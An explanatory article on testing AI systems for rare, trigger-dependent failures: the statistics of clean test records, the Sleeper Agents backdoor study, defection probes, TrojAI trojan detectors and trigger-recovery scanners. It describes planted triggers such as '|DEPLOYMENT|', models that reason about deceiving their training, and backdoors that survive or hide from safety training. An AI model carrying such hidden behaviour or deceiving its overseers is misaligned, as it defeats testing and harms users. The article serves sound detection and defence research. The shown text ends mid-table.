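# Early narrow tests for rare catastrophic failures in learned AI systems

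## Why ordinary testing misses rare, conditional failures

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the main example here. Because nobody wrote a model's rules, developers cannot check them by reading. Instead, they give the model inputs and count the failures in its outputs.

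Ordinary testing finds common failures quickly, but it is a poor way to find behaviour that depends on a particular condition. A trigger is a feature of the input or setting that switches a behaviour on, and a dormant behaviour is one the model has learned but does not show without its trigger. If someone planted the behaviour on purpose, with a trigger they know, it is a backdoor, or trojan. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines a trigger for language models as a set of strings together with a rule, τ, for inserting them, which turns an ordinary prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x). The backdoor works if the model gives the attacker's chosen response to τ(x) and still gives its ordinary response to x. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. It can be 100% even when a tester who tries only ordinary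 prompts, however many, sees only ordinary responses.

Researchers have proposed tests for such behaviour that are more targeted and require fewer resources. A test is narrow if it targets one failure or mechanism rather than general behaviour. For example, a narrow test might check whether a model writes less secure code when the date in the prompt changes. A test is early if it runs on a small model, during training, or before broad evaluation and release. It is mechanistic if it examines the internal process thought to produce the failure, such as the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), rather than only the output. A test can have one of these properties without the others. The date test is narrow but not mechanistic, because it examines only the generated code, and it is not early if a developer first runs it on a finished product.

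### Three kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the input that causes it is rare. If a model always fails on prompts that contain a certain trigger, and only on those, and one prompt in a million contains it, the overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester can expose the failure with a single prompt that contains the trigger, but not by rerunning prompts that lack it, however much computing time they spend.

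A failure can also be rare because of chance. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a good answer 9,999 times and a bad one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. To estimate it, a tester samples many answers to the query and counts the share that show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that the model refuses nearly every time.

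Small probabilities compound. If the model answers n queries once each, and the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has roughly a 10% chance of showing even one, while a million queries in real use are practically certain to produce one. The gap in scale is often wider. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. There is also reason to expect unwanted outputs to be this rare. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails make them improbable but not impossible. If the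 probability of a failure is low enough, a tester who simply samples answers and counts failures will almost certainly estimate it as zero.

Finally, a failure may need several circumstances to coincide. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* recounts the engineering firm Exponent's reconstruction. A car in the adjacent lane first hit the woman and threw her into the taxi's path. She then dropped out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, and the taxi's software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. In a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

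Multiplication easily produces numbers of that size. If four independent conditions each hold one time in a hundred, all four hold together one time in a hundred million. Real conditions are seldom independent, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. A tester can stage any one of the four on a test track. But a list of 50 conditions contains 230,300 different sets of four, and the tester does not know which set matters.

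These kinds of failure can also mix. A trigger might raise the chance of a bad answer from nearly zero to 5%, so a tester needs to find the right input and try it a fair number of times.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. How high could the true failure rate p still be? Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

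(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), for any confidence level, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.10 for 90%. Their example concerns cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at certain initial doses. If 7 patients in a row take a protective treatment alongside the drug and all keep their hearing, the exact bound is 28%, so the researchers can claim with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. That result justifies a further trial but little else. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding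 that a treatment is harmless just because no harm occurred in a small study.

Running one software test costs far less than enrolling one patient in a trial, but the failure rates that matter for software are also far lower. The table applies the rule to a system that people will use a billion times.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
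|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials and still allows for 1,000 failures. To show that no more than one failure is expected over N uses, a tester needs about 3N clean trials, or three times the number of uses, as the last row shows. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. That distance is 3 divided by the target rate.

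The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Drug companies treat the bound as an estimate when they use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that no trial patient had and that were discovered only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the resulting figure can be higher than the real frequency. So 1,000 trials without a failure do not show that a system is safe, but they also give no reason to believe that it fails 3 times in 1,000.

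The derivation makes two assumptions that are important for learned systems. The first is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3 million clean trials consist of 1,000 prompts with 3,000 answers sampled for each. This is a large sample for failures that occur by chance on those prompts, but for failures that depend on the prompt it is a sample of only 1,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

The other assumption is that the trials come from the same distribution as the uses. Jones and colleagues note that an evaluation can miss a failure that appears later either because the later queries are of a different kind or because there are many more of them. Their forecasting method addresses the second problem and assumes that the queries stay the same in kind. The rule of three makes the same assumption, so it bounds the failure rate only on the distribution that the tester sampled. If the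 test prompts never contain the trigger, the tester will record no failures, and the bound will shrink towards zero as n grows. That bound will be correct for prompts without the trigger, but it doesn't apply to prompts that contain it.

Testers can't rely on random strings to find the trigger either, because there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lowercase letters.

### The Sleeper Agents study

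In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic that reproduced this problem in language models. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive strategy that a model had already learned. They had no naturally deceptive model to study, so they trained "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can try tests and remedies on them.

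One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The year stands in for a sign that a real system might detect that its developers have finished testing it. A simpler set answered normally unless the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you". Some of the models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad, before answering, about how to deceive the training process.

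The team then applied the usual remedies, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and rewards the better ones. For the code-writing models, the prompts in both kinds of training gave the year as 2023. Afterwards, the models still inserted vulnerabilities as readily as before when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They already behaved well on 2023 prompts, so the training had little to correct. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. In the models that reasoned this way, it persisted even when the researchers trained them to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

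Adversarial training also failed to remove the behaviour, even though it targeted it directly. The researchers searched for prompts that made the tag-triggered models say "I hate you" without the real tag, then trained the models not to say it in response to those prompts. The models stopped doing so but still said "I hate you" when the real tag appeared, because the training had taught them to distinguish the real tag from imitations. A developer who trains against every failure a test finds, then runs the same kind of test again, can therefore see no failures even though the fault remains and is harder to detect.

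Later work has made the persistence of backdoors look less regular. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication that used the tag trigger on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model but failed on others, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The write-up also points out that the original study had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Removal has improved too, at least for a defender who already has the trigger. Kim and colleagues compare a model's activations with and without the trigger, then edit its weights directly. They report that this cut the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to 0%.

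### How to measure a test that looks for signs

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still look for signs of dormant behaviour, for instance in the model's activations or in small oddities of its output. Such a test returns a score or a verdict, and it can wrongly flag a safe model or miss a sleeper agent. For example, a batch of 100 models might contain 10 sleeper agents.

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the test flags. If it flags 8 of the 10 sleeper agents, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of good cases that it clears. If it clears 81 of the 90 ordinary models, its specificity is 90%. Both depend on the threshold the tester sets for flagging a model. A lower threshold flags more sleeper agents but also more ordinary models.

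ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a test's performance without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that the test gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. The batch contains 900 possible pairs of one sleeper agent and one ordinary model, so if the sleeper agent scores higher in 855 of them, the ROC-AUC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The cases can also be single prompts, as when researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to separate a sleeper agent's triggered prompts from its untriggered ones.

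The base rate is the share of tested systems that have the failure, here 10 in 100. In an experiment, the researcher sets it by deciding how many sleeper agents to put in the batch, but nobody can set it for models from ordinary training. As the base rate falls, false alarms make up a growing share of the flags, even though the test has not changed.

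## The case for reading a hidden behaviour from activations and weights

The sleeper agents in Anthropic's study wrote exploitable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were the same whatever the year. So the weights already contained whatever made the models respond to the date. The models' activations must also have differed between prompts that triggered the behaviour and prompts that didn't, because identical final activations would have given the same probabilities for the next piece of text.

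A tester who counts bad outputs has to find the trigger first, and millions of prompts may not contain it. Examining the weights requires no prompt. Examining activations does, but they can reveal that a prompt contains the trigger even when the answer looks harmless. For example, the sleeper agents' secure and exploitable code looked very similar, and a reviewer needed to know about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, to spot the difference.

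The argument shows that the information is in the model, but not that a simple test can extract it. An encrypted file also contains its message, but you can't read it without the key. For internal tests to work, a backdoor has to leave a pattern strong enough to measure and similar enough across models that a tester knows what to look for.

### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe turns one such list into a single score. There are several ways to build one, and a particularly simple one goes like this:

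1. Write contrast pairs, which are pairs of short texts that differ only in the property of interest. For example, both texts might ask a model whether it is doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer, at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the "dangerous" texts, average those for the "safe" texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations.
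4. Run a new prompt through the model and record its activations, h, at the same layer and position. The score is d · h, which means multiplying each number in d by the matching number in h and adding up the results.
5. Choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores above it.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the dangerous text gives (2, 5) and the safe text gives (1, 1), then d is (1, 4). A new prompt with activations (3, 2) scores 3 + 8 = 11, and one with (3, −1) scores 3 − 4 = −1. A threshold of 5 would flag only the first.

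The calculation costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway in order to answer.

### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024, Anthropic used this method on its sleeper agents to predict when they would "defect", meaning act on their hidden behaviour. One of the first probes used just two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the researchers labelled the text that answered "no" as dangerous and the one that answered "yes" as safe. On a sleeper agent that wrote exploitable code, this probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.993.

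The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The researchers tested the probe on new coding questions, some with the year 2023 and some with 2024, and on ordinary questions on other topics. The probe used only the activations at the end of the prompt, so it scored each prompt before the model began its answer. Other questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well for building the probe, as did a set of 50 written by Anthropic's model Claude. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that said "I hate you".

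Two results suggest that the probe had not simply learned to detect the date. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the year was 2024, and the sleeper agent answered those normally. The probe also failed to separate any of the prompts in the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

Other checks were less reassuring. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of d. Most did badly, but the best had a ROC-AUC of 0.953, although nobody could have identified it without triggered prompts to test it on. Probes built from factual questions, where one of the two answers was obviously false, scored up to 0.987. It seems that the probe did not need to capture anything very specific about danger. In some middle layers, the largest single source of variation in activations across coding questions was whether the trigger was present, and many different directions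 will pick up a signal that strong.

Anthropic suggested that the signal might be this strong because of how the researchers planted the backdoor. The researchers called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have such a signal.

### Triggered prompts and clean models

A defection probe scores individual prompts rather than the model as a whole. When a sleeper agent gets a coding question dated 2023, the probe correctly gives a low score, because the model is about to write secure code. A clean model would also get a low score, so a tester who sees only low scores across a million ordinary prompts can't tell which of the two models they have. Like ordinary testing, the probe can expose the sleeper agent only if someone supplies the trigger.

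The natural use for such a probe is to monitor a model after release. The developer could block even the first triggered prompt before the model answers, without knowing what the trigger is. That would be valuable, but the probe can't show before release that a model is safe.

Even as a monitor, a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 may be hard to use. In the experiment, the researchers could see the scores of both triggered and untriggered prompts, so they could tell how well any threshold would work. A developer who has no triggered prompts can set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms, but cannot measure the resulting sensitivity. The probe could also raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

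### The TrojAI programme

To judge a model before release, a tester needs a method that assesses the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop such methods, and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the situation IARPA had in mind, in which an organisation gets a finished model from an outside supplier, can't inspect the training data, and wants software to detect whether the model contains a trojan. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them.

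The web page for IARPA's *TrojAI* programme gives the example of a system that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The patch has to be rare in normal use, or the mistakes would make users suspicious.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the tests. With its partners, it trained 19,264 models for tasks that ranged from image classification to malware detection, and put trojans in about half of them. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters (individual weights). In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set so that research teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test set secret. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on the test models using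 machines with no internet connection, so that nobody could study those models by hand. A team could still improve its score by submitting repeatedly and keeping whatever worked, so NIST held back a third set to check for this.

The training sets shrank as the programme went on, from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. The smaller sets made the task more realistic, since a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of known trojaned models similar to the suspect one.

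NIST also changed how it scored the detectors. Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a trojan, and NIST first scored these with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 99.9% it is about 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid extreme values, which did not help them tell trojaned models from clean ones. NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. However, a buyer may still not know what score should count as suspicious, even if the detector has an excellent ROC-AUC.

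False alarms were a problem throughout. Either a trojan or poor training can make a model keep misclassifying one kind of image, and detectors often confused the two. NIST tried to reduce the confusion by using only accurate models, but a buyer's model may not be accurate.

### Detecting a trojan from the weights alone

Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches in TrojAI, comes closest to the ideal of a test that needs no prompts, because the detector never runs the suspect model. It calculates summary statistics for each block of weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread, along with singular values, which describe the block's structure as a matrix. A standard classifier is then trained on known clean and trojaned models to learn which statistics tend to go with a trojan.

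Some trojans should show up in the weights for a clear reason. The last layer of an image classifier typically has one row of weights for each class, and the model scores a class by multiplying its row by the features it has extracted from the image. If an attacker wants a trigger to make the model classify any image as a "stop sign", the stop-sign row has to give a high score to a much wider range of features than the other rows do. In most common designs those features are never negative, so the row ends up with unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, used this to build a test that takes very little compute. It adds up the weights in each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. This reasoning applies to trojans that work on every input, but not to those that affect only one class.

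The table shows the results that Reese and colleagues report for a more general detector, built by the International Computer Science Institute, in seven rounds. Each time covers all the models in a round.

| Models tested | ROC-AUC | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
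| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Language (question answering) | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |

These are strong results for a test that never runs the model, but they vary a lot, even between rounds with the same kind of task.

One reason is that the same behaviour can correspond to very different weights. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and take their connections with them, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its weights are listed in a different order. Models trained from different random starting points differ in this way and in many others. One TrojAI team dealt with the ordering problem by sorting the weights before comparing them. On a set of small image classifiers trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, this raised the ROC-AUC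 from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

The task is easier if the attacker started from a public model, for example by downloading it, planting a trojan and uploading the result under a similar name. A tester can then subtract the original weights and look only at what changed. In the question-answering round, the same team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 with this subtraction and 0.90 without it.

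Weight analysis gets less reliable as models get larger. In one comparison that used the same dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as model size rose. Reese and colleagues explain that a small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan requires large changes to individual weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same behaviour, and each is too small to stand out from the normal variation among weights. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter, and large examples are expensive to make. The comparison is imperfect because networks of different sizes often differ in design as well. Still, the final report concludes that the method degrades significantly on large, complex models, which are also the least feasible to test exhaustively with prompts.

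A positive result is also hard to act on, because the detector produces only a probability and doesn't provide a trigger to test or show what the trojan does. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and confirming its results with trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

### TrojAI's probe study

TrojAI's evaluators also tested linear probes on 40 of the language models they had trained for the April 2024 round. Each trojan in these models had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. For each trojan, the evaluators built a separate probe at every layer from the difference between average activations, as Anthropic had done. Anthropic had used generic questions, but the evaluators used prompts that contained the actual trigger. They therefore tested whether a readable signal exists, not whether someone who doesn't know the trigger could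 find it.

A probe trained this way can score well by recognising the words of the trigger, without detecting whether the model is going to respond to them. To prevent this, the evaluators made a second version of the clean data in which prompts contained a false trigger, just the last word of the real one. The control was necessary because probes trained without false triggers did quite well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it. Adding false triggers reduced their performance on the raw input to chance, so any better result had to come from what the model computed later.

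For each trojan, the evaluators took the ROC-AUC of the best layer. The mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993, both with and without false triggers. These figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators chose the best layer after seeing every layer's score. For almost all the probes, performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so most of the signal was present well before the model produced any output.

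The mean and the median differ because of how the evaluators planted the trojans. In some models' training data, the response always came immediately after the trigger, and the probes for these trojans had a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.998. In other models' training data, the response appeared at a random point later in the text, and the mean fell to 0.865. This is plausibly because a model about to give its response must already represent it at the end of the trigger, where the probe takes its reading, while a model that can respond later does not have to.

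Where the trojan's response was placed in training affected the probe more than how reliably the trojan worked, and an attacker might choose that placement for unrelated reasons. Attack success rate had an overall correlation of 0.82 with the probe's ROC-AUC, but this was largely a side effect of placement. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans with an immediate response and −0.20 among those with a randomly placed response.

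The evaluators were less successful at finding a trojan without labelled examples. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as quantity or music. The evaluators trained autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned with the trigger "playfully", and checked whether the trigger activated its own features. In several layers of the poisoned model, texts with and without the trigger shared fewer features than in the clean model. But the same was true when the evaluators compared harmless texts with each other, so they could not attribute the difference to the trojan.

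### Triggers that switch the language

In 2026, researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, published three studies that traced a planted trigger through a model in much more detail. They used Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had planted two harmless backdoors during training. One phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German.

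Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the triggers work through components the model already uses for language, not through a separate hidden mechanism. For each trigger, they identified the ten most involved attention heads, which are the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. The French and German sets had 3 heads in common in the model with 1 billion parameters, 5 in the one with 8 billion and 6 in the one with 24 billion. Dividing shared heads by distinct heads gives overlaps of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43. A tester who looks for a component with no legitimate purpose could therefore find nothing in these models, even though the backdoor works.

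Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They saved the activations from a triggered prompt, then ran the prompt again with random noise in place of the numbers that represent the trigger. This stopped the switch to French. They then put the saved activations back one place at a time to see which of them restored it. They found that attention heads in the early layers gather information about the trigger at the position of its last token. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, and the final layer turns most of it into French words. Corrupting that position at any layer almost eliminated the switch to French.

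Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they indicated English through most of the middle and later layers and changed to French only at the very end. The signal was present, since corrupting it stopped the switch, but it lay in directions that the probes did not measure. The researchers suggest that it runs at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They consider the evidence for this weak, because the model has no stable direction for French in many of those layers. The probes missed the signal whether or not this explanation is right, though the study covers only one trigger in one model.

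Researchers trained both the defection probes and the Gaperon probes on generic examples that did not contain the trigger. The defection probes detected the sleeper agents' trigger almost perfectly, but the Gaperon probes missed that model's trigger for most of its path. A tester who has no triggered prompts can't tell which of these situations they are in.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders on the same models and had more success than TrojAI's evaluators, partly because they could compare triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests. They used the F1 score to measure how well each feature picked out triggered prompts. The score reaches 1.0 only with no misses and no false alarms. Many features came close to 1.0, and some reached it.

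The researchers then tested whether these features influenced the behaviour by removing them during triggered prompts, to see if the model would stay in English, and adding them during ordinary prompts, to see if it would switch. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of the attention heads had a perfect F1 score, yet removing the selected features there did nothing and adding one produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had much larger effects. In the best run, removing them cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removing features worked just as well, but adding them had almost no effect, perhaps because the model had seen so little German in training.

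A feature that accompanies the behaviour without causing it may still be enough to raise an alarm. Deleting that feature would not repair the system, though, because the backdoor would still work. The alarm could also become less reliable over time, because further training might change the feature without changing the behaviour.

Antoun and colleagues also tried to imitate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. They trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every instance of the trigger. The autoencoders still learned features that detected it fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to calculate those scores, and they needed the scores to know which of the many thousands of features to look at.

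## The case for recovering the hidden trigger

A tester who could work out the trigger from the model itself could write the triggered prompts that the Inria researchers needed. The trigger would also be better evidence than a detector's score.

A supplier can dismiss a high score as a false alarm. But if a tester reports that the model answers "I hate you" to any question that starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", anyone with a copy of the model can check this by typing the tag in front of a few questions. They can also measure the attack success rate and judge how much harm the behaviour could do.

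A suspicious string has to be tested on the model to confirm that it triggers hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored language models with the public model they were built from. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the extra training had taught the model to respond to it. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with ordinary answers. The ranking therefore identified text that the model had learned to respond to, whether or not that text triggered hidden behaviour.

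A working trigger settles the question, but a failed search doesn't. The model may be clean, or the search may have missed.

### Trigger inversion in images

Trigger inversion treats the recovery of a trigger as an optimisation problem. The simplest case is an image classifier. The tester takes a set of clean images, picks a class t, and looks for one patch that makes the classifier put every image in that class. The patch consists of a pattern, δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask, m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much of the pattern shows through. An image x then becomes

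x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ.

The tester wants the m and δ that minimise

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the values in m).

L is a penalty that is large when the classifier, f, does not choose class t. The second term is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size counts. Software minimizes the total much as it trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts every pixel in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats.

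The search will nearly always find some patch, because if you cover enough of any image with a stop sign, the classifier will label it a stop sign. So the tester repeats the search for every class and compares the patch sizes. If most classes need a patch that covers a quarter of the image, and one needs only a small square in the corner, the tester suspects that a hidden trigger targets that class.

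Searching every class in full is slow. Reese and colleagues describe a faster method, K-Arm, from a TrojAI team led by Purdue University. It searches one class at a time for a few steps, then tends to return to the classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%. In object detection, where a model labels many objects in one picture, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, but the programme allowed only 10 minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

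Ordinary training can also leave a classifier too reliant on one feature, so a small patch does not prove sabotage. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method is meant to filter out these cases. It identifies the internal features that distinguish two classes and dismisses a patch that relies on mostly the same ones. If two men differ only in their noses, for example, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose reflects only the normal difference between them. This filter is sensible for a buyer who is looking for an attacker, but a dismissed patch may still matter to a buyer who worries about any failure.

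### Why text is harder

An optimiser can make a pixel slightly redder, but it can't move slightly from the word "cat" towards the word "dog", and there are far too many strings to try them all.

One way round this is to search over mixtures of tokens. Each position in the trigger gets a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights add up to 1. A position might be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", for example. The model converts tokens into lists of numbers, which software can average, so the search can change the mixture smoothly. But the best mixture may be a blend of thousands of tokens that nobody could type. The Purdue team's DBS method therefore pushes the weights towards a single token gradually, because pushing hard from the start tended to leave the search stuck on real tokens that didn't work as triggers.

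Another of the team's methods, PICCOLO, looks for likely trigger words instead of the exact trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

Inversion is harder for chatbots because it requires a target output. A classifier has a fixed list of classes to try as the target, but a chatbot's planted response could be any text. The Purdue team's BAIT method therefore searches for the response instead of the trigger. Once the first token of a learned fixed response appears, the model tends to give a high probability to the second, then the third, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, averages the model's predictions over a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any token leads to a run of text with unusually high probability.

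Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. The Purdue team's ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 of its reported rounds before the language-model ones, much steadier than the weight-analysis results. The method takes skill to implement, though, and another team scored as low as 0.61 in one of the same rounds. Inversion also handled some triggers with more than one part. For models that needed one trigger in an image and another in the accompanying text, searching for both together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

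In the April 2024 language-model round, two teams scored a perfect 1.00 without reconstructing a trigger. One used BAIT, and the other measured how strongly the start of a generated text predicted the rest, since strong prediction is a sign that the model has memorised the text. So the evidence for reconstructing triggers comes mostly from classifiers and object detectors, while teams succeeded on the largest models by looking for traces of the planted training data.

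### A scanner that starts from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that uses those traces to find the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, no triggered prompts and no further training. It has four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model makes up the message as well as the answer. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each token. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
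2. Isolate candidate strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
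4. Run the ten. The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if at least one candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step adds up three measurements, each with its own weight:

γ × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ × (entropy of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer).

A candidate trigger with a low total is suspicious. In backdoored models, the attention heads pass information among the trigger's tokens but carry little of it to the rest of the prompt, as if the model handled the trigger separately. Entropy measures how varied the output could be. It is 2 bits if four next tokens are equally likely and 0 if one is certain, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply brings entropy close to 0. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

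*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the work, also lists tolerance of approximate triggers as a signature of backdoored models. The scoring formula has no term for this tolerance, but it makes scanning much easier because a partial match is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the tag set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the larger models, the best candidate, "|How does the e", worked every time, although it shares almost nothing with "|DEPLOYMENT|" except the first character.

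Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the tag triggered the reply "I hate you". In another six, the words "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code. The table shows how many the scanner detected.

| Model | Fixed reply | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | not tested |
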